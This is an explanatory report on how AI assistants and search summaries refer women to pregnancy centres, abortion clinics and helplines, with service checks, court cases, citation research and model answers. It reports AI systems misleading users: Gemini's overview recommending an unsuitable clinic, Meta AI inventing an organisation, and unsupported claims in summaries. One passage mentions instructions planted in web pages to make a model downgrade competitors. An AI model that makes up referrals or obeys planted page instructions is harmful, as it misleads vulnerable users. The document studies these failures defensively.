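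Finally, people who share a moral aim can be right about a fact their opponents get wrong. *New Research on Abortion Pill Reversal's Effectiveness* (2023), from the anti-abortion group Life Issues Institute, says a *Washington Post* reporter wrongly put two of the trial's three haemorrhages in the progesterone group and one in the placebo group. The trial's results show that this complaint is correct. But the article also describes reversal as safe and effective, which the trial could not show.

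## Checking a helpline or clinic and wording the referral

An assistant can't judge from an organisation's record of accurate claims whether anyone there will answer the phone. ACOG can be right about mifepristone and have no clinic to offer a patient, while a pregnancy centre that is wrong about abortion pill reversal may still have a free car seat for a woman who needs one. The truth of a claim about a drug doesn't depend on who asks, but a helpline or clinic suits only some people in some places, and it can move, close or lose its staff.

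### Seven checks on a service

It makes sense to start with the checks that can rule a service out quickly, such as whether a helpline is still operating, before reading its privacy policy.

| Check | Where to verify it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does it exist, and does someone answer? | The organisation's own contact page, then a phone call by the developer's staff |
| 2. Does it provide what the user asked for? | Its list of services, or a public register for that service if there is one |
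| 3. Is it licensed, or otherwise legally able to provide it? | The state health department's register of facilities in the US; the Care Quality Commission's register in England |
| 4. Who staffs it? | Names on its website, compared with the medical or nursing board's register |
| 5. What is its mission? | Its "about" page, its charity or tax filings, and the directories of national networks |
| 6. What does it do with personal data? | Its privacy policy, and whether medical privacy law covers it |
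| 7. Does it serve the user's place and age? | Its eligibility rules and the local law |

The assistant should leave out a service that has closed, doesn't do what the user needs, can't legally do it or doesn't take people of her age. It should leave out Caritas, for instance, when a German woman needs a counselling certificate. It should mostly put what it learns about staff, mission and privacy in the description of the service, because users weigh those things differently. A woman may be glad, for example, to talk to an untrained volunteer who shares her faith.

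A chatbot can do only part of this work, but a developer who keeps a curated list of services can pay someone to call each one. When the assistant has found a service by searching, it can tell the user about gaps in what it could confirm, such as a website that doesn't name a doctor.

Licences cause the most confusion, because "licensed clinic" can mean that the facility has a licence or that someone who works there does. States Newsroom's *Crisis pregnancy centers fight for ultrasound use in clinics without government oversight* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA), a network of more than 1,800 pregnancy centres, says over 1,600 of them operate as licensed medical clinics. But in California, one of the few states that license such facilities, only 92 of 161 centres had a licence in 2023, and in Massachusetts four of about 30 did in 2024. NIFLA may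 be counting centres that work under a doctor's own licence. A lawyer for Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group that represents centres, told Louisiana legislators that centres operate this way.

Louisiana's state auditors reviewed 12 centres, all of which offered ultrasounds and other medical services, and found that none had a facility licence. Nine reported having a licensed physician on staff, but the auditors hadn't verified this. One legislator argued that the scans weren't medicine because their purpose was to show the woman her baby, but the centres' own lawyer called ultrasound "the practice of medicine". An assistant that writes "licensed" should therefore say who or what holds the licence.

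Voluntary accreditation helps a little when checking a clinic. Stanton Healthcare in Idaho pays an outside body to audit its main pregnancy centre, which most centres don't do. But Stanton also offers abortion pill reversal, so accreditation doesn't necessarily mean approval of every treatment.

A centre's mission is easier to check than it may seem, even when its name is neutral. *A Web-Based Geolocated Directory of Crisis Pregnancy Centers* describes CPC Map, a directory compiled by academic critics of the centres. Heartbeat International and other pregnancy centre networks list their own affiliates. An address that appears in both CPC Map and a network's directory almost certainly belongs to a pregnancy centre.

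HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers health providers that bill insurers electronically. A crisis pregnancy centre that bills nobody usually falls outside it. *Crisis Pregnancy Center Industry*, by the Women's Law Project, which opposes the centres, warns that people who call or chat with one therefore lack medical privacy protections. Some helplines and pill suppliers that support abortion access also don't bill insurers, so the assistant needs to check their privacy policies just as closely.

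### What pregnancy centres provide

Researchers at the University of California San Diego made the first national count of what pregnancy centres advertise, using 1,825 centre websites archived between September 2023 and March 2024. The university's *Study of Crisis Pregnancy Centers Reveals Misleading and Dangerous Claims* reports that 91% advertised medical services, including pregnancy tests (85%), ultrasounds (77%) and tests for sexually transmitted infections (54%). Social services, such as adoption support and parenting help, were advertised by 90%. Abortion pill reversal appeared on about 550 of the sites (30%).

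The researchers want tighter regulation, but one also says the centres "provide valuable community services". Their counts are based on the centres' websites, which may not match what visitors get. Since about 70% of the sites did not promote reversal, an assistant shouldn't assume a particular centre does.

Other estimates of how many centres offer ultrasounds vary. The New Mexico Attorney General's *Open Letter re Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2023) cites a study of 607 centres in nine states, 56% of which offered scans. It also states that most of these centres had no medical services beyond urine tests, apparently because its signatories didn't count a limited scan as a medical service. In a survey for 2024 by the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, cited by States Newsroom, 81% of 2,775 centres offered ultrasounds, and they performed 636,514 in total. Each of those centres therefore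 averaged only about five a week, which gives staff limited practice with difficult early scans.

GAO's *Health Care Funding*, a March 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the most neutral description. Centres commonly offer pregnancy tests, counselling about parenting and adoption, and baby supplies such as formula, nappies and car seats, free or at little cost. One centre gave clients letters confirming their pregnancies so they could claim food benefits. Centres generally don't provide a full range of prenatal care. About 70% of their workers are volunteers, and about 12% of those volunteers have a clinical background.

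Baby supplies can come with conditions. The attorneys general write that clients usually had to attend religious programmes to get them. *Examining the inaccurate reproductive health messaging of crisis pregnancy centers*, a 2025 study, describes goods available only to women who continue their pregnancies. Many women would accept either condition but would want to know about it before travelling.

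### Missed ectopic pregnancies

The Massachusetts woman whose ectopic pregnancy went undetected had gone to Clearway Clinic, a pregnancy centre. According to Reproductive Equity Now, an abortion-rights group, she said in her lawsuit that she had searched online for somewhere to get an ultrasound. An assistant could easily refer someone with the same request to the centre today, because it appeared to offer what she wanted.

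After the lawsuit, NIFLA told its members not to scan women they suspected of having an ectopic pregnancy, according to recordings obtained by NBC News and described in The Independent's *Crisis pregnancy center told staff not to give ultrasounds to women*. Its vice president of legal affairs also told centres in a 2025 webinar not to advertise that they can "rule out an ectopic", which she called "near impossible". NIFLA supports the centres and promotes their ultrasound services, so its warning deserves more weight than the same warning from a critic.

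Some centres still make the claim. An NPR report carried by GBH in June 2026 says Campaign for Accountability found 100 examples across 49 states. It also says a single ultrasound can't determine whether a pregnancy is ectopic, while the version carried by Michigan Public says it "usually" can't. The second wording is more accurate, because a scan that clearly shows an embryo in the uterus makes an ectopic pregnancy very unlikely. But at four or five weeks a scan may show nothing, and then doctors need blood tests and further scans to locate the pregnancy.

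A pregnancy centre's scan may be a reasonable referral for a woman who feels well and wants to see the embryo, provided the assistant explains that it isn't a medical check-up. Anyone with pelvic pain, bleeding, shoulder pain or faintness needs an emergency department instead.

### Complaints about abortion providers and helplines

Abortion providers have had serious failures too. Pennsylvania's health department didn't inspect Kermit Gosnell's abortion clinic in Philadelphia for 17 years, and in 2013 a jury convicted him of murdering three newborn babies and of the involuntary manslaughter of a patient. The case shows that a clinic's entry in a state register can be weak evidence that it is safe if inspectors never visit. In February 2025 the New York Times reported on ageing equipment and high staff turnover at some Planned Parenthood clinics, and on lawsuits alleging botched care.

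Privacy is also a concern. In October 2021 hackers took files on about 400,000 patients of Planned Parenthood Los Angeles, some of which included diagnoses and procedures. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica found that at least nine online sellers of abortion pills were sharing visitors' data with Google and other companies. Privacy matters most to women in states with abortion bans, who may fear that investigators will seek such records.

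We can't tell from these cases or Clearway's how often such failures happen, and nobody has compared the two kinds of service on equal terms. These cases are still a good reason to run all seven checks on an abortion clinic as well as on a pregnancy centre.

The Miscarriage & Abortion Hotline does well on staffing because clinicians answer it. UCSF (2026) describes a study of more than 16,000 people who contacted it. In states that later banned abortion, average monthly contacts rose from 183 before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* to 640 afterwards. The study measured demand, so it doesn't show how good the advice was, and one of the researchers works for the hotline.

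### Official links and old listings

A link from a government website is weak evidence that a service is reliable, and it doesn't replace these checks. In August 2023 openDemocracy reported that at least half a dozen British government websites were directing people to pregnancy centres. National Health Service (NHS) and council pages had linked to the Pregnancy Choices Directory, which listed 23 centres. According to Abortion News's digest of these reports, the directory appeared to be a new version of Care Confidential, a charity that had closed after a scandal nine years earlier. The NHS and the councils removed their links, and the directory went offline.

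Perhaps a web editor needed a page on pregnancy support and copied the link from another council. Other official links deliberately reflect government policy. In May 2026 the Trump administration launched Moms.gov, which sends people with difficult or unexpected pregnancies to pregnancy centres. California runs an official website that helps people find abortions. A user can't tell from either government's links who will read her scan.

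The directory's disappearance also left any assistant that had learned its address with a referral that no longer worked. A listing can be out of date even though its number still works. The American crisis line 988 used to let callers under 25 press 3 to reach counsellors trained to help LGBTQ young people. The federal government closed that option on 17 July 2025, saying that it wanted the line to serve everyone. An automated test that only dialled 988 would find nothing wrong, but a teenager who followed the old instructions would not reach one of those counsellors. The Trevor Project, a charity that had answered some of those calls, kept its own line open. Dozens of Planned Parenthood clinics also closed in 2025.

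Each entry in a curated list needs the date someone last checked it, and the check should cover the particular service as well as the phone number. Closed services can reopen, so the developer should also recheck entries it has removed.

### Why the law rarely makes centres disclose their mission

American courts have made it hard to require centres to tell clients about their aims, which would make referrals simpler. In 2015 California tried requiring two notices, neither of which had to say that the centre opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a number to call. Unlicensed centres had to state, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no medical licence and no licensed provider supervising their services.

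In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that both of California's notices probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The notice for licensed centres made them advertise the state's services, including the abortions they existed to oppose. States can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services, but this notice was about the state's. California could have informed women itself with an advertising campaign.

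California had to show that the other notice addressed a real problem, but its lawyer had denied at the hearing that the law was meant to help women who didn't realise what pregnancy centres were. The justices also thought the burden too heavy, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

The four dissenting justices pointed out that in 1992 the court had let Pennsylvania require abortion doctors to tell patients about state materials on help for mothers. They argued that if a state can make an abortion doctor mention alternatives, it can make a pregnancy centre mention abortion. The majority replied that Pennsylvania's rule was part of obtaining consent to a medical procedure, whereas California's applied even if the client never had a procedure.

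Most later cases have ended in the centres' favour. In 2024, Delaware passed a law requiring a notice almost identical to California's second one. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, a centre called A Door of Hope objected that the notice would force it to lie, because it employed registered nurses who provided and oversaw its medical services. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Proposed Consent Judgment* (2026), which a judge signed on 26 June, the state admitted no fault but accepted a permanent ban on enforcing the law. An assistant that uses one fixed sentence about all pregnancy centres will also be wrong about some of them.

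States have also tried to punish misleading statements about abortion pill reversal. New York sued Heartbeat International in 2024, and NIFLA and two centres then asked a federal court to protect similar statements of their own. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for them at a preliminary stage in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. James* (2025). The centres refer women to other providers for reversal and receive no money for it, so their statements are probably not commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily. The judges declined to decide whether the treatment works. In November 2026 the trial court extended the protection to more of NIFLA's members.

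The matter isn't settled everywhere. *California’s $20 Million Assault on Medical Speech Reveals a National Epidemic*, from the conservative legal group ACLJ, reports that California is seeking nearly $20 million in penalties from Heartbeat International and another anti-abortion non-profit over their claims about reversal. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court let First Choice, a group of New Jersey centres, go to federal court to challenge a state demand for its donors' names. WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, backed First Choice. The justices did not decide whether the centres had misled anyone.

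These rulings limit what a state can make a centre say, but they don't stop a private company from describing the centre accurately. Mission disclosure means telling the user about a moral or political aim that bears on an organisation's advice. Many centres won't have to do this themselves, so it falls largely to the assistant.

### Wording the referral

Two or three options are usually enough. If the user is undecided, at least one should be able to help whichever way she decides. That service should come first, followed by those quickest to reach. An assistant that alternates between the two political camps' services to look fair will often put a worse one first.

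A mission needs only one clause, and the clause should say what the organisation does or doesn't do as well as what it believes.

| Organisation | Slanted descriptions | Fair clause |
|---|---|---|
| A pregnancy centre | "fake clinic"; "life-affirming care" | "opposes abortion and does not provide or arrange it" |
| Planned Parenthood | "abortion mill"; "unbiased" | "provides abortions and campaigns for legal access to them" |
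| Heartbeat's reversal helpline | "scam line"; "reversal experts" | "run by a group that opposes abortion; finds clinicians who prescribe progesterone" |

A developer can test a clause by asking whether the organisation's staff would accept it as true and whether its critics would agree that it mentions what matters. The clause is only needed when the organisation's mission could affect the advice. A referral to a Catholic hospital needs to mention its religious rules if a woman wants to be sterilised, but not if she has a broken wrist.

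When time is short, the assistant should give the phone number and the danger signs first, because a woman who is bleeding heavily may not read a second message. Any background should come next, and the assistant's questions should come last.

A user who has already started a treatment should normally go back to whoever prescribed it. In a medication abortion, the prescriber knows the dose, the date and how far along the pregnancy was, while helpline staff have to rely on what the caller remembers. One of the San Diego researchers also tells patients who have concerns during a medication abortion to contact the prescriber. Women who got their pills by post or felt rushed by the clinic also need a second contact, such as their own doctor or another obstetrician.

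If a user asks for a service with a particular outlook, the assistant should find one. A request for an anti-abortion obstetrician is as legitimate as a request for a gay therapist. The assistant can mention what the service won't do and give any urgent safety advice, but it shouldn't argue with the preference or add a service with the opposing outlook.

### "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?"

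The user hasn't said whether she has taken misoprostol, where she lives or what she wants to do. She has probably taken only the first drug, mifepristone, so the assistant should answer for that case straight away and briefly cover the case where she has taken both.

The prescriber is the best first referral because the same clinic can help her complete the abortion or monitor her if she stops. In case the clinic is closed, the Miscarriage & Abortion Hotline is a reasonable backup for an American user because clinicians answer it, as long as the assistant has checked its current hours. In New Zealand, the backup would be DECIDE, the national telehealth service.

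Heartbeat's helpline serves only one of her possible choices, but the assistant should still mention it, since the prescriber may not offer progesterone and some women will want to try it. A good answer might read:

> Yes, you can still change your mind. If you haven't taken the second drug, misoprostol, it's important to call the clinic or service that prescribed your pills before you take it. They can help you finish the abortion or monitor you if you want to continue the pregnancy. Some pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone and others end. Stopping now may carry a higher risk of heavy bleeding than finishing. You need emergency care if you soak two large pads an hour for two hours, faint or have severe pain. If your clinic is closed, you can call clinicians at the Miscarriage & Abortion Hotline (number and today's hours). Your own doctor or midwife can also advise you. Some doctors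 prescribe progesterone to try to continue the pregnancy. No good trial has shown that it works, and the main obstetric colleges advise against it. Heartbeat International, which opposes abortion, runs a helpline that finds doctors who prescribe it. I can give you the number if you want it. If you've already taken misoprostol, the clinic needs to know now, because misoprostol can harm a pregnancy that continues.

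Supporters of reversal could object to the extra step before she gets Heartbeat's number, since they advise starting progesterone within 72 hours. A developer could reasonably include the number in the first reply with the same description, and it would belong there if she had asked how to *reverse* the pill. If the assistant left Heartbeat out, as critics might want, a woman who wanted progesterone would probably search for it alone and might find the helpline on a page that doesn't mention the evidence or who runs it.

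### "Find me a pregnancy centre that won't push abortion"

Pregnancy centres don't provide or arrange abortions, so almost any of them meets the literal request. The user probably wants support to continue her pregnancy, but she may want to talk to someone who won't push her in either direction. A pregnancy centre is a poor choice for that, because the 2025 study of centres' health messages describes staff using stigmatising language to dissuade clients who say they intend to have an abortion. The assistant should answer the more likely meaning and offer to help with the other.

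Suppose the assistant knows she lives in a town in Ohio, and a search turns up three centres, all invented for this example. The phone number on the first centre's website doesn't match the one in its network's directory, so the assistant leaves that centre out until someone can confirm the number. The second takes only teenagers, and she has mentioned she is 31. The third is called Maple Street Pregnancy Center in the model answer. Its website lists current hours, free supplies and limited ultrasounds, and names a registered nurse whose licence appears on the state board's website. The site has no privacy policy.

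> Maple Street Pregnancy Center looks like a good match (address, number and today's hours). It opposes abortion and doesn't provide or arrange it, so staff will encourage you to continue the pregnancy. It offers free pregnancy tests, counseling, baby clothes and diapers. You may want to ask whether you have to attend classes to get supplies and, since I couldn't find a privacy policy, who can see what you tell them. The center does limited ultrasounds, which don't replace prenatal care. An obstetrician or midwife can provide that care, and your county health department can help you find one if you don't have insurance. Bleeding, pain low in your belly, shoulder pain or feeling faint needs care at an emergency department, not the center. If you'd rather talk to someone who won't push you either way, I can look for a doctor or counselor who will discuss all your options.

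The answer doesn't mention Planned Parenthood, which ChatGPT recommended when the Media Research Center asked it for a pregnancy centre. The assistant also doesn't warn her that the centre is "anti-choice" or question her reasons. It should treat a woman who asks for an abortion clinic that won't try to talk her out of it the same way. It should name the nearest clinic that can legally see her, say that the clinic provides abortions, note anything it couldn't confirm, and not mention a pregnancy centre.

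## Why unsuitable services get recommended and what developers can change

Checking services one by one helps only if the assistant starts with suitable candidates, and a web search may not supply them. Campaign for Accountability's *Google Helps Anti-Abortion Centers Deceive Women Searching for Ultrasound Appointments*, published in April 2025, gives an example. Florida allows abortion only in roughly the first six weeks and requires an ultrasound beforehand. Only the doctor who will perform the abortion, or someone who works with that doctor or refers patients to them, can do the required scan.

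The group's researchers created Google accounts for three invented 20-year-old women in Florida, Arizona and Wisconsin, states that all had such a rule. When they searched for "schedule pre abortion ultrasound", Google showed an AI Overview, a summary that its Gemini model writes above the ordinary results. The Florida version suggested Thrive Orlando, a pregnancy centre that does not perform abortions or refer women for them. A scan there would not count towards the legal requirement, and a woman who learned this afterwards could have lost several of her remaining days.

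The researchers then repeated the search in a logged-out browser and recorded the sources. The first five were pregnancy-centre websites, starting with a blog post from a centre in Minnesota. The sixth was an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, which called forced ultrasounds medically unnecessary. Campaign for Accountability faults the summary for leaving that out. But the referral was the worse mistake, since a woman in Florida needs the scan whatever doctors think of the law. Google replied, in The Star's *Google's AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds*, that the overviews are meant to show good information "from multiple perspectives", but more perspectives would not have helped this user find a clinic whose scan would meet the legal requirement.

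### From the question to the phone number

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) recorded most of this process. They sent 651 questions about American home internet providers to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and logged what the models searched for and which pages they used. The percentages may differ for health questions, but an assistant that searches the web for a clinic has to go through much the same steps.

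The model first rewrites the user's question as search queries. ChatGPT usually turned one question into about four keyword searches and kept 43% of the user's words. It also added a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28% of its searches. When Chen and Koudas asked the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of searches overlapped by less than 3%. Rewriting can drop the detail that matters most. If "an ultrasound that counts for an abortion in Florida" becomes "free ultrasound Orlando", a pregnancy centre matches the search well even if its ultrasound doesn't count.

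The search then returns a set of pages, 26 on average for ChatGPT. All 22,315 links that ChatGPT cited came from its own search results, so it can't cite an abortion clinic whose page the search misses. Ranking well on Google doesn't solve this, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50.

ChatGPT cited about three of those 26 pages. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of the difference comes from reading order. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited the first source 60% of the time and the last source 43% of the time. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

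Writing the summary introduces new errors. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. One overview for the parent of a child with a bumped head included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of its cited pages. A referral can go wrong in the same way if a centre's page offers a "limited ultrasound" and the summary drops the word "limited".

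The name and number in an assistant's answer may not come from a page it retrieved. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. If the model finds a number elsewhere, it can wrongly pair it with the name. Meta AI may have done this when it gave a working Heartbeat number for a reversal association it had invented.

### Why campaign pages fill the results

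For years, pregnancy centres have studied what women type into search engines. According to Michigan Public, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted 976 pregnancy-centre websites and found that 188 of those centres had advertised on Google between March 2021 and February 2023. They spent an estimated $10.2 million on advertisements aimed at more than 15,000 different searches, including "how much is an abortion in california". A marketing firm that works for the centres advised them to reach women early, "before the abortion clinic can reach them".

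A centre that knows these searches can also write a page for each one. A Florida centre in Campaign for Accountability's test had a blog post called "Do I Really Need an Ultrasound Before Having an Abortion?" ACOG covers dozens of questions in one bulletin, which is written for doctors and has to be approved by a committee. The bulletin is called "Medication Abortion Up to 70 Days of Gestation", and a woman who has just taken mifepristone is unlikely to search for those words.

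The number of pages can decide the result even if the search engine has no preference between the two sides. Suppose that 500 pregnancy-centre pages and 20 pages from hospitals and colleges match a question equally well, and the engine picks five at random. The chance that all five come from pregnancy centres is

$$\frac{500}{520}\times\frac{499}{519}\times\frac{498}{518}\times\frac{497}{517}\times\frac{496}{516}\approx 0.82$$

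The figures are invented, and real engines don't pick at random, but the example shows that a summary based entirely on pregnancy-centre pages is not evidence that anyone at Google favours the centres.

Local searches can be even more lopsided. Gander Newsroom's *AI chatbots are spreading abortion misinformation to Michiganders* (2025) reports that many abortion providers have left rural Michigan, where a pregnancy centre may look like the only source of reproductive care. On other questions, abortion-rights groups publish more, and they also write pages for AI tools to repeat. A search for abortion pills by post, for example, will mostly find pages by people who support access to them.

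### Writing pages for AI systems to cite

Marketers rewrite web pages so that AI search tools will cite them more often or more prominently, a practice they call generative engine optimisation. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) lists the usual methods, including adding citations to credible sources, repeating keywords, polishing the prose and adopting a more authoritative tone. Researchers measure success by how many words of the answer draw on the page and how early those words appear.

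Research from 2024 reported large gains from such rewriting, but it changed one page at a time within a fixed set of sources. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods on more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including controversial debate questions. Most of the methods had little effect, and the gains shrank as more competitors used them. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads worked much better.

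Chen and Koudas reached a similar conclusion from 468,037 citations in two markets. In their main data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites use such blocks more often, and the advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website. The same happened with author details, summary boxes and the hidden markup that describes a page to search engines. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that the commercial health sites ChatGPT cites often have this markup, recent dates and statements of medical review. It suggests that these features may compensate for the sites' lack of institutional standing. The features may well reassure readers, but their presence on cited pages doesn't show that ChatGPT cited the pages because of them.

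The property that did hold up was how closely a page's title or best paragraph matched the questions people asked. Among pages on the same site, those that matched one standard deviation more closely received about 15% more citations. But page properties explained only about 3% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while what its search retrieved explained about 32%. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, which is to find out why a particular page goes uncited and fix that fault, but nobody has yet shown that it works on commercial engines.

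These results suggest that a campaign group gains more from writing many plain pages, each answering one real question, than from technical tricks. ACOG could write such pages too. A page headed "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?" would take some committee time but would probably reach more women than another edition of the bulletin.

Some ways of influencing a model's recommendations are dishonest. Puerto and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added instructions to web pages to make the model downgrade a competitor. Developers need to filter out such text, whichever side writes it.

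### How models weigh the pages they read

In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that language models judged web pages mainly by their relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of quality such as scientific references. Research from 2026 shows that models also respond to who the source is, but not reliably.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media post appeared twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it over the government source. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't count helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

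The models treated copies of an opinion as extra evidence, though Goldman argued that copies add none. This is worrying for referrals because hundreds of pregnancy centres promote the same Heartbeat helpline. When Schuster and colleagues listed two agreeing social media sources above a single copy of the text, the models mostly stayed with the government source. A fairly simple remedy is that developers could merge near-identical pages into one entry before the model reads them, although this is harder with real websites, which reword what they copy.

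Well-known names also affect what models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on equivalent news stories and research papers attributed to different sources. The models strongly preferred some sources, and instructions to ignore the source mostly failed. Some of these preferences were sensible, since the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and only 19% for papers on computer vision. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit these preferences by imitating trusted names. They didn't test medical associations, but a model that responds to the words "American College of" could easily give the small American College of Pediatricians more weight than its membership justifies.

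Models can also mistake scientific-sounding claims for good evidence. In Pradhan and Goley's *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models read a group chat in which four people gave conflicting estimates. One person described a sound method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. The impossible statistics increased that person's influence about three-quarters as much as valid ones did. Yet the models nearly always spotted the impossible margin when they reviewed the same claim on its own. Prompts to check the statistics made some models more sceptical of both the impossible figures and the valid ones.

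Having the model rate each page before it writes the answer made little difference in a small trial. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that the model's score on a test of truthfulness rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. That test didn't involve clinics, where the useful check is who runs them. A model can't learn that from a name like Thrive Orlando. It would have to look the centre up, and these experiments don't show whether models do so unprompted.

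Chen and Koudas's work on brands suggests why referrals can favour opposite political sides. ChatGPT named well-known brands from memory, often without a page to support them, while small companies appeared mainly when a cited page mentioned them. Planned Parenthood is well known, so a model may suggest it even to someone who asked for a pregnancy centre. Whether the model suggests an independent abortion clinic or a local pregnancy centre depends much more on what the search finds. Applying the findings to these services is a guess, because Chen and Koudas studied internet and software companies. A developer could test it by asking for referrals with search on and off.

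### What Google and Yelp learned from labels

Google began labelling abortion advertisements in 2019. Its *Healthcare and medicines* policy requires anyone in the United States, Britain or Ireland who wants to advertise on searches about getting an abortion to obtain a certificate first. Advertisers declare whether they provide abortions, and Google reviews the information before labelling the advertisement "Provides abortions" or "Does not provide abortions". In 2022, after two Democratic members of Congress complained, Google extended the labels to some search results and map listings, according to TheBlaze's *Google announces that it will place a disclosure label on health clinics*.

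The wording is factual and treats both sides alike, but it leaves out a lot. Google's *About abortion advertising application and disclosures* puts organisations that refer women for abortions but don't perform them in the "does not provide" group. A charity that arranges abortions elsewhere therefore gets the same label as a pregnancy centre that opposes them.

Enforcement has been patchy too. In 2023 a search for "planned parenthood" produced no labels because Google treated it as a general query. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found pregnancy centres advertising a "Free Abortion Pill". When Bloomberg asked about one such headline in 2022, Google and the centre blamed each other. In a later test, Campaign for Accountability found the same centre using the headline again.

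In that test, 209 of the 313 advertisements came from pregnancy centres that promoted ultrasounds without saying that the scans wouldn't meet the state's requirement. Campaign for Accountability calls all of them deceptive, including some from centres in other states, which is a broad use of the word. But the count shows that an accurate label can leave out information a woman needs. If she is looking for a scan, she may read "Does not provide abortions" and reasonably assume that the scan will meet the requirement.

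In 2022 the business-review site Yelp wrote its own notice for pregnancy centres, telling users that they "typically provide limited medical services and may not have licensed medical professionals onsite". Twenty-four state attorneys general objected in a letter. *Federal court sides with Texas in Yelp lawsuit*, in the evangelical publication Decision Magazine, reports their complaint that Yelp had put the notice on every centre, including those with licensed staff, but on no abortion clinics. Yelp then changed the wording to say that the centres "do not offer abortions or referrals to abortion providers". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), Yelp saw no need for a notice on abortion clinics because it had no credible evidence that consumers misunderstood the clinics' services.

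Texas sued Yelp anyway in September 2023, claiming that the first notice had deceived consumers. A Texas judge dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it in October 2025, and the state's Supreme Court declined to intervene, MediaPost reported in September 2026 (*Yelp Must Face Texas Suit Over 'Crisis Pregnancy Center' Warnings*). These rulings concerned whether Texas courts could hear the case, so Yelp may still win on whether the notice was misleading. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues in *Yelp v. Paxton* that the First Amendment bars a government from imposing its own idea of editorial fairness on a private company.

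The attorneys general had a point about the first notice, because "may not have licensed professionals" casts doubt on centres that do have them. The second notice describes what the centres don't do, which anyone can check. A company that writes labels for an assistant can avoid many such objections by describing each organisation separately and saying whether it provides the service the user asked for. The company may still be sued, since Yelp's correction didn't end the case.

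### Remedies and their costs

Each of the remedies below changes a different part of the process, and none would prevent every bad referral.

| Remedy | What it would change in the Florida case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Curated directory | The assistant could name only clinics whose scans someone had confirmed would count | Staff must recheck entries; small or new services get left out |
| Trusted-source list | The summary would draw on state and hospital pages | Such sites may not list local clinics; official pages can be wrong or political |
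| Licence lookup | The assistant could confirm that a clinic may legally operate | Registers differ by state, and a licence doesn't show that a scan will count |
| Mission label | The user would learn that Thrive Orlando opposes abortion | Someone must write and defend each label |
| Fixed answer | Everyone would get the same reviewed explanation of the rule | It goes out of date and may not fit the user's situation |
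| Naming no services | Thrive Orlando would not appear | The user has to search alone and meets the advertisements |

Agnoli and colleagues recommend the second remedy, in which Gemini would prioritize academic and government sites. Google's overviews cited more commercial publishers than its ordinary results did, and the overviews' sources scored slightly lower on four of six quality measures. But source quality barely correlated with answer quality (0.10 on one quality scale and −0.05 on the other), and overviews that cited nothing did about as well as the rest. A trusted-source list may therefore improve medical facts less than hoped. It could help more with referrals, because addresses and opening times have to come from a current page.

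They also want Google to switch overviews off when a question is too complex or risky. There is a strong argument for this, since doctors had named a specific error to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22% of the overviews made one. But on 413 questions about possible emergencies, the overviews recommended care with the right urgency 95% of the time, and switching them all off would lose that advice. An assistant that won't name a clinic can still tell someone with heavy bleeding to go to an emergency department.

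Fixed answers suit a few common, urgent questions whose medical answer rarely changes, such as what to do after taking mifepristone but not misoprostol. Clinicians can write the text in advance, and the assistant can add a local phone number from the curated directory. Recognising the question is harder, because people word it in many ways. If the trigger is too broad, a woman who asks about mifepristone for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, will get advice about continuing a pregnancy.

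For most other questions, a developer can let the assistant search but control how it searches and how the results are handled. At least one query should keep the user's exact requirement, including the place and any legal condition. Software can then merge copied pages and add a note on who runs each site. Before the assistant gives a phone number, it can check that the name and number come from the same directory entry or the organisation's own contact page. These steps make the answer slower and more expensive, so they make sense only when the assistant is about to name a service.

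### Who compiles the list and how to appeal

Most of these remedies depend on a list, and whoever compiles it influences which organisations people find. A developer's staff can act quickly, but they may share political views and know little about local clinics. A health department knows which facilities it licenses, but its political leaders can change what it recommends. A professional college can judge medical care but may overlook services that compete with its members. Campaign groups often know the organisations best, including the ones they oppose. Their directories are useful for finding facts, but a group shouldn't decide whether its opponents appear on the list.

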